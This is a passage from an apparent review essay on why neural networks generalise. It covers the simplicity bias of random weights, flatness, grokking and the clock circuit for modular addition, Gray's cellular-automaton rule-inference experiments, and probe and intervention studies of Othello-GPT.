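Gradient descent searches through a network's weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a single unit has an input x that is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 1, always 0, copy the input, or reverse it. If we choose w and b at random between −1 and 1, each constant function comes up 3/8 of the time and each of the other two 1/8 of the time. The constant functions come up more often because they take up more of the space of possible weights, even though nobody built in a preference for them.

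Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Among ten billion networks with random weights, some functions appeared repeatedly. If all functions had been equally likely, the networks would almost certainly have computed ten billion different ones. The frequencies followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the researchers estimated that probabilities span 39 powers of ten. The common functions all had short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method.

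They had expected this because of a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound holds because anyone who knows the architecture can specify f in about −log₂ P(f) bits. A function that random weights often compute therefore has a short description, apart from the fixed number of bits needed to describe the architecture.

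The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The bound also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, which is why the experiment was necessary. The bias has a drawback too, because the network generalised badly when Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on complicated target functions.

To extend the argument from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent chooses roughly evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave this assumption some support in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They combined the bias of random weights with the evidence from the data, and accurately predicted how often trained networks would arrive at different functions in tasks with yes-or-no inputs.

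They also report that the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions with complexity. Roughly 2^K functions take K bits to describe, so a learner that chose evenly among all functions fitting the data would nearly always end up with a complicated one. If each function instead has a probability of about 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total share, and the choice between levels depends on the data. Each new yes-or-no label rules out about half of the remaining complicated functions, but a correct simple function fits every label. Furman assumed this bias, which resembles Solomonoff's prior, when explaining the experiment with shuffled labels.

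Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They had GPT-2 networks with random weights generate ten-token sequences from only two tokens, and simple repeating sequences came up exponentially more often than irregular ones. They also took number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula got longer, and the largest GPT-3 model had a stronger bias toward simple sequences than a much smaller one. The result for trained models is more relevant to rule inference, because an untrained network can repeat tokens without having inferred a rule.

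### The optimiser and flat solutions

Gradient descent also affects which solution training finds. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. If both weights start at zero, each training step raises them equally, so training ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues report that gradient descent from zero finds this smallest solution for linear models in general. The result also depends on where the weights start. If they start at (1, 0), training ends at (1.5, 0.5), and the model gives different answers to new inputs.

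Much of the discussion of inductive bias in deep networks has been about flatness. A solution is flat if the weights can change a little without the loss rising much. There are two reasons to expect flat solutions to generalise. They take fewer bits to write down because their weights don't need to be precise, and they occupy more of the weight space, so training is more likely to find them. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which extra, misleading training data pushed networks towards bad solutions, with errors on new data ranging from a few percent to almost 100%. The networks' performance correlated closely with a robust measure of flatness.

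Flatness is hard to define, though. A network that computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x) computes the same function whether its weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (100, 0.01). Adding 0.01 to w₂ changes the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to show that a flat solution can be made sharp without changing the function. The usual measures of flatness therefore can't by themselves explain why one function generalises better than another.

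The choice of optimiser also seems to matter less than many people thought. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reports that training on the whole dataset at every step works nearly as well as the usual method of training on small random batches. He also cites work by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Random guessing is impractical for large networks, so this is evidence about small problems. But it suggests that good solutions are common among the weights that fit the data, and that gradient descent doesn't need to be especially good at finding them.

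Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which Furman hopes will explain how training favours short programs, makes the idea of volume more exact. Some solutions have many more directions around them than others in which the weights can change without affecting the function. The theory assigns each solution a number λ, which is lower when more of the nearby weights do equally well. Unlike ordinary flatness, λ stays the same under rescaling. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution for which

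n × loss + λ ln n

is lowest. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 100. The learner prefers the first until it has seen about 104,000 examples, and the second after that. The theory is about a learner that weighs up all possible weights at once, however, and gradient descent follows only one path through them. It also treats a complicated rule and a large table alike if they have the same loss and the same λ.

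### Architecture and soft preferences

The large differences between networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that architecture affects which solution training picks. A convolutional network slides a small detector across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about ears in one corner applies in the others. The network without convolution has to learn about each position separately. Attention, the main operation in transformers, has a different bias. It lets each token draw on other tokens according to their contents, and if nothing marks the tokens' positions, reordering the input just reorders the output. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists this among the biases of current networks, along with depth, which suits complicated functions composed of simpler ones.

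But an architecture's bias needn't rule anything out. Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which make some solutions impossible, from soft biases, which only make them less preferred. He illustrates this with a polynomial whose higher powers cost more:

loss = error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient of a given size is penalised 512 times as heavily on x¹⁰ as on x. The polynomial will fit a straight line if the points lie on one, but it will use the higher powers if it can't fit the data well without them. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data. A 150th-degree version described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise.

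Wilson uses this to argue that Zhang and colleagues' results are not especially mysterious. Like Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's averaging method, the polynomial shows that a network's ability to fit noise and still generalise is not evidence that the network has found a program.

Soft biases can also be surprisingly effective. Wilson reports that Gruver and colleagues found trained vision transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when an image shifts sideways. Convolution is supposed to guarantee this consistency, but the way these networks reduce an image's resolution partly undermines it. The transformers learned the consistency from data, without such a guarantee.

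### Starting weights and varied data

The size of a transformer's starting weights can determine whether it memorises combinations or learns their parts. Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training transformers on pairs of simple operations and testing them on a pair they had never seen. The data and the architecture allowed both solutions, but transformers that started with small weights tended to learn what each operation did and combine the two correctly. Those that started with large weights tended to memorise the pairs.

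Earlier training also gives a network a starting point. The 2020 paper *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* describes networks trained first on randomly labelled photographs and then on new photographs. The first stage sometimes helped the networks learn real labels, because even random labels let a network pick up properties of the images. It sometimes hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

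The variety of the training data has a similar effect. More cases take more capacity to store, so varied data should favour the rule. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained few different problems, the transformers treated every new problem as if it were one of those. Above a certain number of training problems, they could solve new ones too. This fits the mixed view well, because the same kind of network either relied on stored problems or solved new ones, depending on the data. But general fitting methods can solve regression problems without anything one would call reasoning, so the result doesn't show that variety always leads to the generating rule.

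### Simple in which language?

Even if networks prefer simple functions and the world follows simple rules, networks may not find those rules, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. In Goodman's example, "grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

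Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that explanations of deep learning overlook this problem. Older theorems connect good generalisation to the low capacity of a class of models. The models themselves don't have to be simple, since a class of only two models has low capacity however complicated both are. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model, which depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. Counting parameters doesn't provide the connection either. The curve sin(αx) has only one parameter, but for suitably placed points, α can be chosen so that the curve's sign matches any pattern of positive and negative labels, which means a single number can encode all the labels.

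Wilson thinks that such a theorem has existed for decades. Choose a language before looking at the data, and suppose that a model takes K bits to describe in it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a model of 1,000 bits can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new data than on its training data. A table of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. At that size the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Wilson cites work that applied this approach to a network with millions of parameters and guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

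Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such bounds but reply that they are useful only if some short model in the chosen language fits the data. Whether one does depends on the data, and the bound can't explain it. Both sides seem right. The bound can show that a particular compressed network will generalise, but the reason such a network exists must lie in how the network's language matches the world.

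One possible explanation for the success of machine learning is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this success might be evidence for the claim, but then the claim can't also explain it. People also collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. A more modest approach is to look for structure in one field at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that real photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

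The evidence that one bias suits everything is mixed. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images, and found that vision networks learned to classify them well. Teney and colleagues argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) that the simplicity bias comes from a standard component of networks, and that it is close to ideal for images but not for tables. These findings are compatible, since a bias can beat guessing by a wide margin without being the best available.

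### When the simplest answer is a shortcut

Even with the description language settled, the simplest function that fits the data may not be the right one. Suppose that most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and most of the camels stand on sand. A green background is much easier to describe than the shape of a cow. A network that has learned to rely on the background will label most new photographs from the same source correctly, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this shortcut learning in 2020.

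A shortcut is a heuristic that depends on how people took the photographs. It differs from a stored table because it gives answers for photographs the network has never seen, and from the generating rule because a cow on sand is still a cow. Wilson's bound doesn't rule out the shortcut, since the guarantee is the same for a short description of "green background" as for an equally short description of a cow, and it covers only new data from the same distribution. A network could also use the shortcut for most photographs and memorise the exceptions, which would give it a perfect training score without any concept of a cow.

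*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes that simplicity should sometimes count against a solution. Vision took millions of years to evolve, and engineers needed decades to imitate it, so a trivial solution to a hard visual problem probably relies on something superficial. The paper proposes training a small network first. If it does well on a supposedly hard task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. The suggestion is sensible, but it depends on people knowing beforehand which problems are hard, and some apparently hard problems do have short solutions.

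### What each view needs the bias to be

The brute-force view requires a bias towards functions that change little between similar inputs, which is enough for good interpolation. The rule-inference view requires training to favour short procedures even when they give different answers to similar inputs, as many short rules do.

Most of the evidence for a simplicity bias doesn't show whether networks favour short programs or functions that are insensitive to changes in the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability correlated with both how well it compressed and how little its output changed when the input changed. The odd-or-even rules that standard networks struggle to learn separate these two properties, because each rule is short but changing any bit that matters reverses the answer. At least on this test, networks seem biased toward insensitive functions rather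 than short programs. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms, and on some of these problems it learns shortcuts that generalise poorly.

A preference for insensitive functions can still suit a rule-governed subject such as language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that language models have a soft bias towards such functions and another towards information locality, roughly the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Both biases appear to match real properties of human language. The paper cites an experiment in which models found every artificial "impossible" variant of English harder to learn than English. So a network may learn much of a language's structure because it is a kind of structure that networks learn easily,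 and this success would tell us little about how well they learn other kinds of rules.

The mixed view needs a rough measure of the tradeoff between storing cases and learning rules. Mingard and colleagues' result suggests one for small networks, where each extra bit in a function's description requires about as much evidence as one yes-or-no label can supply. Nobody has shown that this holds for large language models. Modular addition is a good test of all three views because adding 1 to either number always changes the answer, and researchers know exactly what a network would have to compute.

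## Small networks trained on a known rule

An experimenter who invents a task knows its rule exactly and can compare it with what a small network computes after training. It is harder to check whether an image network has found the rule for recognising a cat, because nobody can write that rule down. Researchers have made the comparison most thoroughly for modular arithmetic, where a network may start getting unseen cases right long after it has memorised its training examples.

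### Learning long after memorising

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to complete tables much like the table of 49 sums. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

In Power and colleagues' best-known example, the operation was division (x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y), and the network trained on half of the table. It got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly perfect accuracy after close to a million. They called this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped the training after 50,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its training examples.

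Networks trained on less data took longer to do well on held-out examples. For the operation that combines two rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on about 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less of data added 40–50% to the typical time. With much more data, the scores on training and held-out examples rose more or less together.

Networks also learned a mixed table that used division when y was odd and subtraction when y was even. But for x³ + xy² + y, they memorised the training examples without generalising within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. That formula is at least as short as the mixed rule, so a rule's length was a poor guide to whether networks could learn it, as it was with the odd-or-even rules.

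### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through these examples, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

A clock does modular addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hours start over after 12. The network does something similar on several dials at once. It places the number n at an angle of 360° × kn/113 on the dial with frequency k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Since a full turn returns to the same point, the sum lands at the same angle as its remainder after division by 113.

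For example, 100 + 21 is 121, or 8 modulo 113. On the dial with k = 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6°. Ignoring full turns, 100 is at 140.18° and 21 is at 216.64°. These angles add up to about 356.81°, which is the position of 8.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it has to add angles by the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

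sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

For 100, the cosine is −0.768 and the sine is 0.640. For 21, they are −0.802 and −0.597. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.616 + 0.382 = 0.998, and the second gives a sine of −0.514 + 0.458 = −0.056, which together correspond to an angle of 356.81°.

The network then scores every candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others. On a single dial the margin can be tiny. The number 0 sits only about 3° from 8 when k = 14, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials. With all five weighted equally, which is roughly what the network does, some of the candidates for 100 + 21 score as follows.

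| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |

Nanda and colleagues showed that their networks use sine-like patterns to compute the answer, so Hasson and colleagues' warning that such patterns may be mere by-products of fitting doesn't apply to these networks. When they removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the signals that determine one network's answer, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. When they instead removed everything except those frequencies from the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing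 did slight harm. Four more networks, which started from different random weights, used the same method with other frequencies.

The network's first layer is still, in effect, a stored table that gives each of the 113 symbols its place on the dials. This table has far fewer entries than a list of all 12,769 answers. The trigonometric method would work for any whole number, but the network can apply it only to the symbols in the table, which has no entry for 150, for example.

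### Why the network changes its method

The network learns the rule gradually, even though its accuracy jumps suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured its performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. It memorised the training examples in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the trigonometric circuit, even for the examples it had memorised, while its loss on new sums stayed high. That loss fell sharply only over the next few thousand passes, as the memorised answers disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution had been adding noise that drowned out the general one.

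The proposed explanation relies on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the trigonometric method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. With enough examples, the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay gradually removes the stored answers.

The effects of changing the amount of data fit this account. The network generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% it hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. Networks trained on sums modulo 53, where there are fewer to memorise, needed weight decay five times as strong to generalise. Networks trained on 30% of the sums modulo 401, where there are many more, learned the general method from the start.

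Solomonoff's ideal learner would need about 15 sums modulo 113 to favour a 100-bit rule. These networks failed with about 2,550 sums and succeeded with about 3,830.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) tested the idea in reverse by taking networks that had learned the general method and training them further on much less data. Their accuracy on new sums fell, often to nearly zero, which the paper calls ungrokking. So a network can lose a rule it has learned if memorizing the remaining examples becomes more efficient. Finding the rule also took more data than keeping it. Networks that had already learned it still got about 70% of new sums right after further training on 800–1,000 examples, while a network starting from scratch needed about 2,000 to do as well.

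This is probably the best direct evidence that training can favour a compact procedure over a table that fits the training data equally well. But much of that preference came from regularisation that the researchers added. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never switched from the table to the procedure without weight decay or another form of regularisation. However, the division example from Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in training can act as a substitute.

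A late jump in test accuracy, known as grokking, is not enough to show that a network has found a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. Large weights can fit the training data perfectly, but only weights of a moderate size do well on new data, so a network that starts with large weights fits first and generalises later. They used this finding to produce grokking in tasks with images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same delay in models that aren't neural networks. The case that a network has learned a rule for modular addition therefore depends on the analysis of its weights.

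*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) points out that these explanations describe what changes during grokking but don't predict when it will happen. The timing is very sensitive to details of training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a result by Lee and colleagues that amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient can make grokking over 50 times faster.

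### The same sums by another method

Networks can also add correctly without the clock method, which has to multiply sines and cosines together. Attention makes this multiplication easy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input.

The networks with fixed attention still put the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. If the disc is cut into slices like a pizza, the network only needs to find the slice that contains the midpoint.

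The weakness of this method is that opposite points have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both end up there, although the answers are 8 and 10. The score for a candidate c is therefore

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. The clock formula lacks this factor, so the two methods predict different scores. For a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums and three circles together gave it for 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

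Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention could depend on the input, and found a sharp switch from one method to the other. Networks on both sides of the switch got every held-out sum right, so testing their answers could not have distinguished them.

Many networks used neither method. Among those that got all the held-out sums right, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% of the four-layer networks had arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found a version of the trigonometric method in every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised, but they tried a narrower range of designs. It is therefore too early to say that networks which add correctly have usually found a method as neat as the clock.

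A network that looks messy may still have found a neat method that nobody has recognised. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which made them look much messier than the ones that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, the same remainder that 2 × 4 = 8 leaves when divided by 7. Once researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the network's structure was as simple as in the addition case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits for addition all implement a single abstract algorithm.

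### A rule with one entry missing

Someone who holds the brute-force view can still object that the network may be interpolating in a well-chosen space, since numbers that are close together on the circle have sums that are close together too. In the preprint *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tries to rule this out with a task where judging by similarity always gives the wrong answer.

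The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together by a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This is exclusive-or (XOR) extended to three inputs, so the whole rule fits in a table of eight entries.

| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
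| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a learner knows every entry except the one for 101, which should be 0. The three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, differ from it in one cell, and all give 1. Of the other patterns, the three that differ in two cells give 0, and the one that differs in all three gives 1. If the learner predicts by a weighted vote among the known patterns, 0 can't win as long as closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including common kernel machines and random forests.

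In training, Gray left the hidden pattern out of the loss wherever it occurred, so the network never received a correct answer for it. But the network had to predict four consecutive steps, using its own prediction for each step as the input to the next, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in later steps. Here is a short stretch of a row, with 0s on either side, in which the middle cell has the pattern 101.

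| | Start | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0010100 | 0110110 | 1000001 |
| Same rule, but 101 gives 1 | 0010100 | 0111110 | 1011101 |

After one step, only the middle cell is wrong, and the loss excludes it. After two steps, the three middle cells are wrong. The loss again excludes the centre cell, where the correct row still has 101, but includes the two beside it. The network passes on probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, so gradient descent can trace those two errors back to the hidden entry.

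The results were mixed. A run counts as a success in the table below if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cases right.

| Rule | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 150, one of 8 patterns hidden | 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, the six patterns that had failed in every run | 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 patterns hidden | 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
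| Rule D, with predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 50 passes | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, predicting one step only | not stated for this control | 0 of 10 |

The eight early successes all came with 010 or 101 hidden. With longer training, every run succeeded for four of the other six patterns, while three of ten runs succeeded for 000 and four of ten for 111. Rule D uses five cells instead of three. Gray attributes the better results on Rule D to its 24 visible patterns, which constrain the hidden ones more tightly than the seven in Rule 150 do.

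Rule D gave the most reliable results, but it is not a pure XOR rule, so the proof that similarity fails doesn't cover it. With one step, the networks scored 63%, about what they would have got by always giving the most common hidden answer. This failure is expected, because a single step contains no information about the hidden entries.

On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right, then rose sharply in the runs that succeeded. With only two possible answers, a score near 0% means the network consistently gave the wrong one, as a learner relying on similarity would. So these networks seem to have started with something like interpolation, and most had not got beyond it after 50 passes.

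Gray also fitted a formula with eight coefficients to the outputs of two networks that got every hidden case right. The formula fitted exactly and had the form of XOR. But eight coefficients can fit any table of eight entries, so the fit confirms which function the networks compute, but not how they compute it. The answer couldn't be read from the signals after the first layer but could be read perfectly after the second, which is a better clue to how the networks compute it.

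### Unseen pairs of operators

The second experiment tested whether a network could combine two familiar operations in a pair it had never seen. Gray used seven operations on binary numbers, such as XOR and shifting all the digits one place. Each example gave the network four numbers connected by two unnamed operations, and a fifth number to use in a new calculation. The network had to name the operations and write out the new calculation step by step. Each network trained on 48 of the 49 possible ordered pairs of operations.

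The networks got 41.8% of the new cases right, averaged over all 49 choices of the missing pair. The best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%, and a nearest-neighbour method got none. But the networks' accuracy ranged from 9% to 73% depending on the missing pair, compared with 88–94% on pairs they had trained on. The networks did much better when they wrote out the intermediate values. In the best of the four cases Gray studied closely, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% when the network only named the operations.

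Each operation had appeared many times in other pairs during training, so the networks were recombining familiar parts, as the mixed view would predict. A method that estimated a table for each operation and then tried every pair scored over 99% on the seven pairs listed, so the training data contained much more information than the networks used.

### How much an existence proof establishes

If "networks can only interpolate" means that they can only predict by a fixed measure of similarity, any one of the successful runs on Rule 150 is enough to refute it. The runs don't refute Domingos's kernel formula, which can hold for a network that has learned a rule.

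Gray says that the result concerns what the architecture can do, not what any large language model does. Other limits remain, such as the failure of many transformers on inputs longer than those in training. A small network trained on a single chosen rule also can't show how often networks go beyond interpolation.

The phrase "never seen" in the title also needs care, because the networks were still supervised indirectly. Gray showed with an exact solver that two steps of the automaton always determine the hidden values, so the networks recovered something that their data already implied. Hasson and colleagues could describe this as fitting the later rows. But working out an unobserved cause from its observed effects is a large part of what people mean by inference. Astronomers, for example, predicted Neptune's position from its pull on Uranus before anyone had identified the planet.

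A more practical reservation is that the automaton experiment didn't train its networks the way language models are usually trained. The hidden entry left a trace in the automaton because each prediction became the input to the next. Language models usually learn from existing text, with the correct earlier tokens as input even where the model would have predicted something else, so a wrong guess doesn't spoil the predictions that follow. The experiment with pairs of operators did train its networks this way, but Gray has no proof that similarity must fail there.

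## What has been found inside larger models

The network that learned to add modulo 113 was trained only on pairs of numbers and their sums, and it learned a method that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Language models are trained on text about a wide range of subjects, and nobody has explained a whole one in comparable detail. Researchers have instead examined parts of them, along with medium-sized networks trained on board games, street routes and planetary orbits. They have found some surprisingly accurate internal models of the world and many shortcuts that work only in limited cases, sometimes in the same network.

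### Probes and interventions

While a network processes an input, each unit outputs a number called an activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe is a formula that uses the activations to estimate something, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. It multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers fit the probe on examples where they know the answer and test it on new ones.

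A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but that may mean very little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that the input may give the answer away before the network has computed anything. Garg compares each score with a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from all of it:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

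One of Garg's networks had to combine the results of several studies without being given how much the true effect varied between them. On a different kind of data, the probe's score for a quantity the network needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40 (1 would be perfect). The ceiling on that score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that the network had stopped representing the quantity.

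A network may also fail to use information that a probe can read. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play noughts and crosses, then showed them boards that can't arise in a real game. A probe could distinguish these boards from legal ones perfectly, yet the models still chose moves as usual.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter changes some activations partway through a run, lets the run continue, and checks the output. Ablation sets activations to zero or to an average, and patching replaces them with activations from a run on a different input. If a probe decodes "this square is empty" from certain activations, then editing them to mean "occupied" should change the output as an occupied square would.

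### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between that disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next square. Nobody gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the fact that discs have colours.

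Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, was tested on new games, so it could not have been recalling whole games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another network was trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% when they applied it to an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the worry that such a flexible probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the activations.

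The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's reading of one disc changed to the other colour, then let the network finish its computation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing or wrongly included move as an error. Over 1,000 positions it averaged 0.12 errors, whereas a network unaffected by the edit would have averaged 2.68. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. None of these boards appeared in the training games, so the network can't have been matching them to stored positions.

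Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time. The earlier linear probe had failed because whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. This is an exclusive-or pattern of the kind Gray used, which a linear probe can't compute. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations changed a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

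So a network trained only to predict moves can build a model of the board and use it. How well it does so depends on the games it learns from. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts tests that Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran in 2024 on a network trained on championship games. When two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the same moves are legal after both, but this network sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after the other. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. The difference could be due to the variety of the data, since experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, or to its quantity, since there were only about 112,000 championship games to train on.

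### How the network works out the board

A person following an Othello game updates the board after every move, up to 60 times. A transformer with eight layers can't do 60 steps in sequence, so it has to work out the board another way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model combines many small rules, each about a few squares. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belonged to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error.

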